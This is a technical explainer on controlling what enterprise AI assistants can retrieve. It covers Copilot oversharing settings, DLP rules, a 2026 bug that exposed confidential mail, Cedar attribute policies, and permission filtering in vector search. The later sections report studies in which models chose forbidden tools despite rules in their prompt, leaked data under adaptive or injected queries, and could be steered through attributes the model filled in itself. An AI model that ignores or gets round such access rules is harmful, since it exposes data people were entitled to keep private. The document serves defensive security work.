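Restricted Content Discovery doesn't change any permissions. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes it as a way to protect high-risk sites while the organisation checks their permissions. It doesn't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and it doesn't stop Copilot from summarising a document that the user has open. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to take effect in search and Copilot. Microsoft also warns that overuse makes answers less accurate, because Copilot has less material to use.

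Until last summer, a file from a restricted site could also reappear if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) scheduled that exception to be removed in late July. Office365ITPros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), an independent account of the change, stresses that people with access can still open the files directly. This setting would therefore be reasonable for the salary workbook during the week in which HR corrects the permissions, but it would be a poor substitute for correcting them.

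Settings that only hide content also stop working when the supplier stops supporting them. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that Microsoft will not transfer existing configurations to the newer control, and that hidden content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. The settings that organisations had used to keep Copilot in SharePoint off particular sites had an earlier deadline. Microsoft would stop honouring them from 1 November, according to Asböck's *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites* (2026). Either change would affect an organisation much less if it had already removed the excess permissions.

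### Sensitivity labels and exclusion rules

A sensitivity label is a mark, such as Public, Internal or Confidential, that stays with a file or message. Some labels also encrypt the item. An administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing items with a certain label. In attribute-based access control terms, the label is an attribute of the object, and processing by Copilot is an action that the rule denies even when the user is allowed to read the item.

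A firm that already stops staff from emailing Confidential documents to outsiders still needs a separate data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* separates the Copilot policy from the older ones for mail and files.

Even a correct rule covers only part of what Copilot handles. According to Microsoft, rules based on labels apply to mail sent since 1 January 2025 but not to older mail or to calendar invitations. DLP can't scan the contents of files that users upload with a prompt, and a policy change can take up to four hours to take effect. Copilot may still list a barred item in its citations, and the file's name alone can disclose information, as with "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" in the sketch that John describes.

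Whether the rule applied also depended on where a file was stored. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the software previously looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address. The rule didn't apply to labelled files on a laptop because they had no such address. Microsoft changed its Office programs to supply the label directly, which extended the rule to local files.

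Each new product can create another path to the same data. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a post on the blog *Information security and compliance*, lists an expansion of DLP to Copilot Cowork, a separate Microsoft assistant, among November's updates. The expansion still did not cover sensitive items that nobody had labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep such items out of Cowork's answers if software had already classified them as sensitive. Its release is estimated for January 2027. Minasyan also recommends having software apply labels automatically, but the rule does not cover any sensitive file that the software fails to recognise.

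### The confidential-mail fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised mail labelled Confidential in organisations whose rules prohibited it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes the incident using Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The advisory, dated 3 February, attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

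TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not disclose how many organisations or messages the fault affected, or when the defect entered the software. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft said nobody received a summary of mail they could not already open.

That limits the harm, since people can normally read their own sent mail and drafts. But such a rule is meant to keep certain content out of the assistant even when the user may read it, and it failed completely for two folders. Sent messages can also quote what other people wrote. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, including incoming mail.

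The labels and the customers' rules were correct, but Copilot could reach the mail by a path on which the software did not apply the rules. This violated complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system must check every access to every object. Because a label has no effect on a program that doesn't check it, an organisation that relies on labels has to know every path by which its assistant obtains data, and test each one.

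After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros ran a simple version of such a test by sending a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The firm could put a similar message or file, each with a different invented name, in every folder, site and drive that its assistant reads, and repeat the test after updates. Office365ITPros notes that sent mail is an obvious place to check, which raises the question of how Microsoft tested the rule before release.

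### How common oversharing is

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations deploying Copilot, but gives no rate. More specific numbers come from companies that sell remedies. Copilot Consulting expects an organisation with 10,000 users to have 200 to 400 sites open at the top level to everyone except external users, and 300 to 500 sites that need their permissions restructured. These figures, published with a script for finding such sites, are estimates rather than survey results. They also include sites that are open to everyone for good reasons, and leave out individual files with their own permissions.

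The firm can measure its own rate more reliably. It could draw passages at random from its planned index and ask each passage's owner whether everyone with access needs it. If a sample of 300 contained no overshared passages, the firm could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. But 1% of 10,000 passages is 100, and a single salary review could cause most of the harm, so sampling can't replace the search for sensitive items.

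### Cleaning everything or starting small

The firm could correct all its permissions before launch, or connect a few approved sources and add others as it reviews them. A full clean-up also limits what a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password can reach. But it delays the launch, and it is never quite finished because employees keep sharing files during the review. EPC Group, a consultancy that sells such work, advises clients to restrict discovery on high-risk sites first, then correct permissions, and finally enforce safer defaults.

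Microsoft's blueprint allows a smaller start. Minasyan describes an optional first phase that gives some users Copilot with access to up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. Microsoft allots two to four days to this phase for customers on one of its standard plans. Microsoft benefits from giving a short estimate, but choosing some safe sites is much easier than repairing all the unsafe ones.

An approved list also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the firm forgets to include the shipping rates, a clerk will ask for them, but if it forgets to put the salary workbook on an exclusion list, nobody may notice until the assistant quotes it. With an approved list, early answers will be incomplete, and staff will press for more sources before anyone has reviewed them. The firm should still add a source only when its owner has approved the access to it, however popular it is.

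An organisation that builds its own index can easily start with a small set of documents, because the assistant's search can't return a document that nobody has indexed. This is harder for Copilot customers, who will lose their list of approved sites when Restricted SharePoint Search ends. Microsoft's recommended replacement requires administrators to select the sites to hide instead. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, adds that the change may require extra licences.

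The invented firm has its own index, so it can start by indexing the returns policy, product manuals and shipping rates. The support team needs these every day, and they contain no personal data. Meanwhile, HR can correct the workbook's permissions, and the other high-risk items can be corrected next. Unreviewed sources can stay out of the index without delaying the launch.

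## Writing rules with roles and attributes

The returns policy, product manuals and shipping rates need only one rule, because everyone at the firm may read them. Once the firm adds customer correspondence or HR files, it needs rules that software can apply to each request. Its written policy might let support clerks read material for their own department and region and refund valid claims up to a personal limit, but bar them from approving refunds they proposed. A developer can translate it part by part:

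| Part of the written policy | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Support clerks may issue refunds | Whether the requester holds the support clerk role |
| Up to a personal limit | Whether the amount is within the limit in the requester's staff record |
| Own department and region | Whether the passage's labels match the requester's |
| Not refunds they proposed | Whether the proposer and the approver are different people |
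| Valid claims | Nothing, until the firm defines "valid" |

Written policies often contain words like "valid" that a decision point can't evaluate. The firm can replace such a word with a fact its systems record, such as a delivery more than five days late, or leave the judgement to the clerk.

### Starting with roles

The firm could begin with one role for each job, such as support clerk, accountant and HR officer, and separate roles for the assistant and the nightly refund job. Many organisations need nothing more. If every accountant may read the same files at any time and from anywhere, extra conditions add work without adding protection. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) explains that role-based access control assumes a role's permissions change slowly, even if people join, leave and change jobs quickly. It also works best when one organisation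 defines all the roles. Designing the roles can take months, but afterwards an administrator can easily see who has which permissions.

Roles stop being enough when access depends on several things at once. Suppose the firm opens a fourth sales region and gives every passage one of three sensitivity levels. The clerk works in support, serves the northern region and has clearance for level 2. If the firm gave her a separate role for each of these, she could read everything about the north and everything at level 2, including HR files, because a user has the combined permissions of all their roles. To limit her to passages that meet all three conditions, the firm needs a role for each combination of department, region and level, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 roles.

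A single attribute rule can replace these roles by comparing the passage's department, region and sensitivity with the employee's. Adding a fifth region would require 9 more roles, but no new attribute rule. However, the firm has to maintain the labels that the rule compares. Three labels on each of 10,000 passages make 30,000 values, and three attributes for each of 600 employees make another 1,800. Software can copy most of these values from folders and staff records, but they will only be correct if those sources are.

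Kuhn and colleagues show that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, so ten attributes could require 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules. In their example, four of the ten attributes rarely change, such as a person's position or office, and six change often, such as the time of day. If an organisation builds roles from the first four and rules from the other six, it needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. These are worst cases, because one rule that compares two values can cover many combinations.

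"Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control" describes three ways to combine roles and attributes. Attributes can determine which role a person holds at a given moment, or the role can be just one attribute among many. In the third design, called role-centric, the role sets the most a person can do, and attribute rules can only reduce it. The person's permissions are then P ∩ R, where P is the set of permissions the active roles allow and R is the set the attribute rules allow.

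The role-centric design suits agents best. If a developer makes a mistake in a condition, the assistant may read too many support passages, but it still can't change payroll records because its role doesn't include that action. The drawback is that an administrator has to change a role to grant any access it doesn't already include.

### The clerk's reading rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Each rule has an effect (permit or forbid) and a scope that specifies the requester (called the principal), the action and the resource. Optional conditions follow the scope (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

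In plain words, the clerk's rule is that a member of staff may read a passage if it belongs to their department and region and is no more sensitive than their clearance allows. In Cedar, the firm could write:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"Staff",
  action == Action::"ReadPassage",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.department == principal.department &&
  resource.region == principal.region &&
  resource.sensitivity <= principal.clearance
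};
```

Sensitivity and clearance are numbers from 1 to 3. The same rule works for an accountant in the south, whose attributes have different values. A second permit rule would cover documents such as the returns policy, which belong to no region and are open to all staff.

A Cedar request has only one principal. To apply both the clerk's permissions and the assistant's, the enforcement point can send a request for each and release the passage only if Cedar allows both. The assistant needs its own rule because it serves all three departments.

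Before the firm uses a rule, Cedar's validator can check it against a schema, which lists the types of users and resources, their attributes and the possible actions. The validator would reject a rule that misspelled "clearance" or compared a region with a number.

### Default denial and conflicting rules

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. If no rule matches, it denies the request, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. The firm could forbid refunds to any account under fraud investigation, and no permit rule added later could override that.

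Other languages handle conflicts differently. In XACML, the policy writer chooses a combining algorithm for each group of rules. One algorithm denies everything that no rule permits, but another permits everything that no rule denies, so a forgotten deny rule leaves data open. In Rego, the language of the open-source decision point Open Policy Agent, policy writers define the default and how to resolve conflicts, which is flexible but leaves more room for mistakes.

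Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), the graph-based standard that NIST is considering for agents, combines its policies using one fixed method. The table compares all four.

| Language or standard | Form of the rules | Advantage for agents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Short permit and forbid rules | Software can compare two versions of a policy exactly | Needs separate requests for the clerk and the assistant |
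| Rego | Logic programs | Can express many kinds of policy | Authors must define defaults and conflicts |
| XACML | Nested policies in XML | Handles amounts, times and other conditions | Hard to list everything one person may access |
| NGAC | A graph of users, objects and policies | Treats a program's rights separately from its user's | No conditions on the environment, such as time |

The last two rows rest mainly on *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards* (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2016). An NGAC request identifies both the user and the process (the running program). XACML does not distinguish a process's capabilities from its user's, which is a serious gap when the process is an agent with a narrower role than the clerk. But XACML is better at handling numbers, such as a refund limit. The comparison is ten years old, and Ferraiolo belonged to the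 group that wrote the NGAC standard, as the paper discloses. More recently, Booth and colleagues also judged NGAC suitable for agents, partly because an event can trigger a change in its policies.

Speed is rarely a good reason to choose between these languages, because an agent spends far longer waiting for its language model than for an access decision. Speed matters more if the firm must check thousands of passages for each question. Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar was 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego on three example applications, but they were testing their own language.

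Cedar is a reasonable choice for the invented firm. Its rules are short enough for a department head to read with some help, and its fixed handling of defaults and conflicts removes two common sources of error.

### Attributes for agents

Rules for staff mostly use facts from the personnel directory. An agent's requests also depend on why it is acting and what it has already done, so the firm needs further attributes:

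| Attribute | Example of a rule | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Acting user | Refund only within this clerk's limit | The signed token |
| Task | Read only the customer record attached to this ticket | The ticket system |
| Purpose | Use delivery addresses for claims, not for marketing | The application the clerk opened |
| Session history | Make no more than one refund per ticket | A log kept by the enforcement point |

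The task attribute can narrow access a great deal. The clerk may be allowed to read thousands of customer records over a year, but while she works on one complaint, the assistant needs only one of them. In Cedar, the application sends facts such as the current task with each request, in a record called the context.

Session history is harder to use because the answer to a request can change after every action. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a conflict-of-interest rule that bars a user who has seen one set of data from reading another. They found that NGAC can express some history-based rules that XACML can't. With Cedar, the firm's own software would have to keep the history and include the relevant part in each request.

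Booth and colleagues raise several questions about these attributes that have no agreed answer: whether an agent's identity should include details that last for only one task, how an agent can convey its intent, and whether policies can adjust when an agent gains new tools. Intent is the hardest to establish because the obvious source is the agent's own statement.

### How attribute rules fail

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. A rule produces an error when it refers to an attribute that the passage doesn't have. If the passage has no region, Cedar ignores the clerk's permit rule and refuses her request. She will probably complain, and somebody will then add the missing region label.

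A missing attribute is more dangerous in a forbid rule. Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to read passages whose category is "salary", and one salary review has no category. Cedar ignores the forbid rule, so the assistant can read the review if any permit rule matches. The safer version forbids every passage unless it has a category and the category is something other than salary:

```
forbid (
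  principal == Agent::"Assistant",
  action == Action::"ReadPassage",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has category &&
  resource.category != "salary"
};
```

The validator can detect the first version's mistake if the schema marks the category as optional. If the schema requires every passage to have a category, the firm must make sure that every passage has one.

Attributes can also be wrong or out of date. If 2% of the firm's passages have the wrong department, 200 passages are open to the wrong people and closed to the right ones. If the directory updates only overnight, a clerk who moves to another region in the morning keeps her old access all day. According to NIST's *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (2019), confidence in access decisions depends on the accuracy, integrity and timely availability of attributes. The paper also recommends restricting each attribute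 to a list of allowed values, which would prevent "North" and "northern" from being treated as two regions.

Some attributes come from the person or program asking for access. If employees can edit the department in their own profiles, they can give themselves access to HR files. An agent creates the same problem if its model fills in the purpose field, since the model may take the purpose from a customer's e-mail. Ordinary code should set every attribute that can widen access, using a source the requester doesn't control. The firm also needs rules about who may change labels. Ferraiolo and colleagues report that NGAC applies the same decision process to changes in attributes as to requests for data, while XACML has no direct way to impose a policy on such changes.

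A set of rules can become too complicated for anyone to review. Kuhn and colleagues warn that finding out what one employee can access may require running a large set of rules in exactly the order the system uses, which can make it impossible to determine the risk attached to a job. The firm could have a computer evaluate all 6 million pairs of person and passage, but the result would hold only for one moment if the rules also depend on the time, the task and the session history. The role-centric design helps because a reviewer can still tell from the role the most that any employee or agent could do.

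### Letting a language model decide

A language model can interpret a role described in ordinary sentences and doesn't need a label on every document. Some researchers have therefore used models to decide whether to grant access.

In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system in which a model first judges whether a question suits the user's role. The system then adds the role to the search, generates an answer, checks it against the retrieved text, and has the model judge whether the user may see it. They tested four models on 389 questions about spells in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each class of character may use only certain spells. The system was supposed to block 261 of these questions and allow 128.

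The F1 score combines precision (the share of blocked questions that needed blocking) and recall (the share of questions needing blocking that the system blocked). ARBITER scored 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model. A static filter that only compared the user's role with each document's labels scored 0.93 to 0.94.

The small gap in F1 obscures a larger difference in the most important error, which is letting forbidden questions through. With the best model, ARBITER's recall was 0.91 and the static filter's was 0.98. Out of 261 forbidden questions, ARBITER therefore let through about 23 and the static filter about 5. ARBITER's precision implies that it also refused roughly 35 of the 128 legitimate questions. Lorenzo and colleagues call the gap a potential security vulnerability where the stakes are high. They did not measure the delay that the extra steps add.

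The comparison may overstate how well ARBITER performs relative to the static filter. Some of the static filter's errors occurred because the answering model had learned the game's rules in training and could describe a spell without retrieving the document. A private firm's salaries are unlikely to be in a model's training data, so the static filter would probably leak less of that data.

In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to make access decisions for a system in which students submit and review homework. They report that it decided correctly in 98.5% of test cases, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based rules and 14.5% for role-based rules.

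These numbers don't show that models apply policies better than rules do. A program generated the test cases and computed each correct answer by evaluating the written policies, so a complete set of rules would have scored 100%. The attribute-based system failed every request to grade homework, where the policy requires at least two reviews. An ABAC rule can check that requirement with one numerical comparison if the system records the number of reviews. The low score shows only that the comparison system lacked the necessary rules or attributes. Zisad and Hasan leave attacks on the model, including prompt injection, to future work.

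### Telling a model to follow the rules

Developers more often leave access control to a model by listing the rules in its prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with enforcement outside the model. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role, some indirectly and some by falsely claiming authority. The agent had 71 to 182 tools to choose from. In the first condition it received no guidance, in the second the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, and in the third a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

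| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The program also checks each call against the agent's role before running it, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. It reads the role from a signed token, so a false claim of authority in the prompt doesn't change the role. In a test on a single machine, preparing the filtered list typically took about 1.5 milliseconds.

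The other percentages are less certain because all three models are small and Uppala required them to choose a tool, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test with 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 was free to decline and made no tool call in 99% of cases, even with the rules only in the prompt. Stronger models may follow such rules more reliably. But the separate program works the same way with any model, while a firm relying on rules in the prompt would have to measure their reliability again for every new model and every new kind of attack.

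Removing tools can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use, such as by refunding the wrong customer. It also depends on correct tool labels and an honest token issuer. Compared with putting rules in the prompt, removing tools raised success on ordinary permitted tasks from 78% to 82% for Llama but lowered it from 61% to 49% for Qwen.

A third approach changes the model's internal calculations. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that different permissions in the prompt shift a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, in a small number of consistent directions. The method learns those directions and adjusts the hidden states to match the user's permissions while the model writes its answer. It was tested on hospital documents, with four roles and four levels of access for each. The better of its two versions disclosed restricted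 information in 0.0% of answers with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. When the rules were only in the prompt, the rates were 9.0% and 42.2%. Under attack, the Llama model disclosed restricted information in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT and 14.0% with the rules only in the prompt.

PERMIT could help when one record contains both permitted and restricted details that software can't easily separate. But another system must supply the user's permission level, so PERMIT doesn't replace the decision point. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and present PERMIT as an addition to existing access control.

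Results like these may not hold against a determined attacker. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that most used general question-answering data and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. In its own experiment, a filter stopped a model from copying long strings of private text, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them along the way still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

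A model can safely have a smaller part in the decision if it can only remove access. The firm could require permission from its Cedar rules first and then let a model block answers that look inappropriate. The model might wrongly refuse some requests, but it would never give anyone access that the rules deny. However, a model that made errors at ARBITER's rate would refuse more than a quarter of legitimate questions.

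### Models as drafters and explainers of rules

The case for using models to write rules is stronger. The people who know what a policy should achieve are usually lawyers, HR staff or department heads, and few of them can write Cedar. Zisad and Hasan review several attempts to help them. Lawal and colleagues used a model to extract subjects, actions and conditions from policy documents and convert them into structured rules. Vatsa and colleagues found that a model wrote more accurate rules when its prompt described the syntax of the policy language. A model could also explain an existing rule to a manager, or tell the clerk why the system refused her request.

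A drafted rule can look right but be wrong, and the manager who asked for it may be unable to tell. According to Zisad and Hasan's review, the results depend heavily on the prompt, and rules generated in large numbers may conflict with each other. An error in a rule can also do more harm than an error in a single decision, because it affects every later request the rule covers.

A firm can check a rule before using it, which it can't do with a decision that a model makes on the spot. Cedar's analysis tools translate two versions of a policy into logical formulas and search for any request on which they differ. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer rewrites rules that bar interns from creating task lists. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool finds a request showing that it would also stop interns from seeing the lists they own. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on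 average.

The firm could have a model draft a policy change, run the validator and the comparison, and show the department head a few requests whose outcome would differ. She doesn't need to read Cedar to notice that a support clerk would gain access to a salary review. The tools can't determine whether a policy is the one she wanted, so somebody who understands the policy still has to approve it.

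Explanations need a similar check, because a model asked why the system refused a request may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Cedar reports which rules determined each result and which ones produced errors. If the firm gives the model that report and the text of the rules, the model can explain the actual reason in plain language, and an administrator can compare the explanation with the report.

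## Filtering what the assistant can retrieve

The firm now has rules for which passages the clerk may read, but search software doesn't apply them unless somebody builds them in. A retriever ranks passages only by how well they match the question, so the best match for the clerk's question about pay rises may be a salary review.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap and find it in keyword search as well as embedding search. Under their condition for secure retrieval, a system returns passage d to user u for question q only if

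relevance(q, d) > θ and permit(u, d) = true,

where θ is the lowest score that counts as a match. Many systems return the best five passages instead of using a fixed threshold, but they still need the permission test. A stricter threshold can't replace it, because a salary review that answers the question perfectly would pass any threshold. For the clerk, the permission test covers both her own rules and the assistant's, which leaves 200 passages, or 2% of the index.

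### Copying permissions into the index

The retriever can apply this condition only if it has a record of who may read each passage. People set permissions on documents, but the index holds passages, so the software that splits a document must copy the document's permissions to every passage. An HR manual split into 60 passages needs 60 copies of the same permissions. The copies include any overly broad permissions on the original.

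Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes an indexing program that can access only selected SharePoint sites, in line with least privilege. The program copies each document's permissions into fields of the search index, and the search filters on those fields when a user asks a question. The fields hold permanent identifiers from the staff directory because the names of people and groups can change.

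If the fields list departments instead of individual employees, the clerk's move to finance needs only one change in the directory. A change to a document's permissions must still be applied to all of its passages, which is one reason *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method as brittle when policies are complex or change often.

The index applies the old permissions until an update arrives. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its embedding when a system stores the two separately. A single database that changes both in one transaction has no such gap. Their measurement excludes the usually much longer delay before a change in SharePoint or a mail system reaches the index.

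The firm can shorten that delay for the final five passages by checking them against the source system just before they enter the prompt. This is practical because it takes only five live checks per question, rather than 10,000.

### Three places to apply the filter

The firm can remove forbidden passages after the search, exclude them during the search, or keep them in a different index.

| Method | What the search covers for the clerk | Main advantage | Main weakness |
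|---|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering | All 10,000 passages | Works with almost any search software | Can discard nearly every result |
| Pre-filtering | The 200 passages she may read | Fills every place with permitted passages | Needs a database that can filter as it searches |
| Separate indexes | Only the indexes open to her role | Keeps forbidden passages out of reach of a faulty filter | Duplicates passages that several roles share |

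### Filtering after the search

In post-filtering, the retriever searches the whole index, and other software then checks each result and removes those the user may not see. The check can use a separate authorisation system with up-to-date permissions. OpenFGA is an open-source system of this kind, and its guide *RAG Authorization* describes document-level checks that work with any vector database (a database that stores and searches embeddings).

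The difficulty is that forbidden passages take up places in the results. Suppose the search returns 25 candidates to fill 5 places in the prompt, and the clerk may read 2% of the index. If permission is independent of rank, the expected number of permitted candidates is

25 × 0.02 = 0.5,

and the chance that there are none is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60.

The assistant would receive no passages for about 60% of her questions, even when one of her 200 passages contains the answer. It would receive all five passages for about one question in 8,000.

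Retrieving more candidates helps, but the number has to be large. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) uses an inflation factor, which is the number of passages in the index divided by the number the user may read. For the clerk, this is 10,000 / 200 = 50, so the search needs 250 candidates to find five permitted passages on average. Even with 250 candidates, it would find fewer than five for more than 40% of questions.

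In practice, whether the clerk is allowed to read a passage is related to how high it ranks. She mostly asks about support, so passages written for support will rank higher than chance would predict, and post-filtering may work well in a demonstration. It will do worse than the calculation suggests when she asks about a subject that other departments have written about at length. If HR has 100 passages on parental leave and she is allowed to read only one, the assistant can use that passage only if it ranks in the top 25. Otherwise, the assistant may tell her that the firm has no parental leave policy.

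Post-filtering also takes text out of the database before checking whether the user is allowed to see it, so other software, such as a re-ranking service or a debugging log, may receive forbidden text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore rates the method as the easiest to build but insufficient on its own.

Even if post-filtering removes every forbidden result, the search has already run over the hidden records, and its behaviour can depend on them. Espiritu and Cash (2026) found in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that this can indirectly reveal what those records contain, and they consider post-filtering fundamentally flawed for databases that accept flexible queries. An assistant that sends only one fixed type of search gives users less opportunity to exploit this than direct database access would.

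### Filtering inside the database

Pre-filtering applies the permission test as part of the search, so the search returns only passages the user may read. For the clerk, the database can simply select her 200 passages, compare the question with each and return the best five. Han and colleagues note that such a scan is faster than a specialised index when the group of passages is small.

Searching millions of passages this way would take too long, so large systems use approximate indexes. HNSW, a common type, links each passage to others with similar meanings, and the search follows these links towards better matches. If the search ignores forbidden passages, it may lose the links that lead to permitted ones. Newer designs add links to address this problem. Filtered-DiskANN uses passages' labels when creating links, and ACORN gives each passage a longer list of neighbours so that enough remain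 after filtering.

Many databases offer row-level security, in which an administrator attaches a permission rule to a table and the database applies it to every query. This is safer than relying on developers to add the rule to each query, since they might forget. But row-level security only guarantees that the database won't return forbidden rows, and a search may still process them.

Sources disagree about pgvector, a widely used extension that adds embedding search to the PostgreSQL database. Arceo and Narsing recommend it as a product that can filter during the search without losing good results. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) combined pgvector with PostgreSQL's row-level security and classify the result as post-filtering on a shared index, with the usual loss of speed or completeness. Which description is right probably depends on the configuration. Before choosing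 a product, the firm should test how many of the clerk's best permitted passages it returns.

### The effect of filtering in an experiment

Arceo and Narsing tested filtering with three invented tenants, groups that share a system but must not see each other's data. The tenants were finance, engineering and legal departments, with 100 documents each and some overlapping topics. For each configuration, they ran 300 permitted queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents. They counted a probe as a leak if it returned any forbidden passage.

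Filtering by user and document attributes reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero. The unfiltered rate was so high because the probes deliberately searched for other tenants' documents. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings, where passages from different tenants were very similar, 52% of unfiltered queries leaked. Neither unfiltered rate is an estimate of how often a clerk's everyday questions would retrieve a forbidden document.

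The result with the filter is more general because the filter doesn't depend on the wording of the question. The researchers also ran 90 probes containing instructions meant to defeat the restriction. Without the filter, 62% or 80% of these retrieved forbidden passages, depending on where the agent's software ran. With the filter, none did. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) presents a system that uses the same principle. A fixed rule permits or denies each document before the model receives it, without using the text of the request.

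The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Confirming the user's identity with another server took about 14 of these, finding the right document store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than 1. The model took three to seven seconds to answer through an outside provider, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the filter. In the artificial benchmark, filtering also raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' passages no longer took up places.

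The leak rate was the same whether the agent's software ran on the user's computer or on the server, as long as it called the filtered search. But a modified program on the user's computer could call an unfiltered search instead, if one existed. Running the agent's software on the server prevents this, though it added about three seconds per request in the experiment. The firm should therefore put its enforcement point on a server that the clerk's computer can't bypass.

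Arceo and Narsing also measured post-filtering's recall, which is the share of the correct passages that the search returned in its top five. Their software retrieved five times as many candidates as it needed, as in the example of 25 candidates for 5 places.

| Passages in the index | Recall under post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

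At the size of the firm's index, the search found only 1% of the passages it should have. No forbidden passage got through at any index size.

The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact numbers. In every row, recall equals 100 divided by the number of passages. Real documents would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so it probably reflects how the researchers constructed the test. They also report that databases able to filter during the search keep recall at 1.000, but sqlite-vec, the database in their main experiment, could not do this.

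### Separate indexes for separate roles

The firm could instead build one index for each department and send the clerk's questions only to the support index. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 passages are open to all three departments and the other 9,600 each belong to one. Each shared passage needs three copies, so the total is 9,600 + 3 × 400 = 10,800 passages, or 1.08 times the original storage.

Organisations with many overlapping roles need far more storage. In the HoneyBee experiments, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Dividing the data further, by user or by each distinct combination of roles, increased storage more than fiftyfold but made searches less than twice as fast. It is therefore sensible to divide an index no further than by role.

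HoneyBee is a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. An administrator sets a limit on storage and a minimum recall. The software estimates how long searches would take under different arrangements and divides the documents into partitions, copying some documents into more than one. For each combination of roles, a routing table records the set of partitions that is fastest to search and contains everything those roles may read. Some partitions still mix permitted and forbidden passages, so the system also needs a filter. Zhong and colleagues report searches up to 6 times as fast as PostgreSQL's row-level security, with 1.4 times the storage.

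Han and colleagues developed a more detailed method called VEDA. It first groups passages that exactly the same roles can read. It can then copy a group into another index, which uses more storage, or merge two groups, which doesn't but may mix in passages that some roles aren't allowed to read. VEDA repeatedly makes the change that saves the most search time for the storage it uses, until it reaches the storage limit or finds no further improvement. When a question arrives, it first searches the indexes that contain only permitted passages. It then searches the mixed ones more widely only if they might contain a better match.

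Han and colleagues report that VEDA was 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than HoneyBee on three datasets, with queries spread evenly across roles. A variant, EffVEDA, was 8.46 to 32.59 times faster than HoneyBee and took much less time to prepare than VEDA. On a dataset of a million items, dividing the data took 2 to 4 seconds with EffVEDA and 77 to 1,339 seconds with VEDA. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and assumed that roles and permissions stay fixed while the software builds the indexes.

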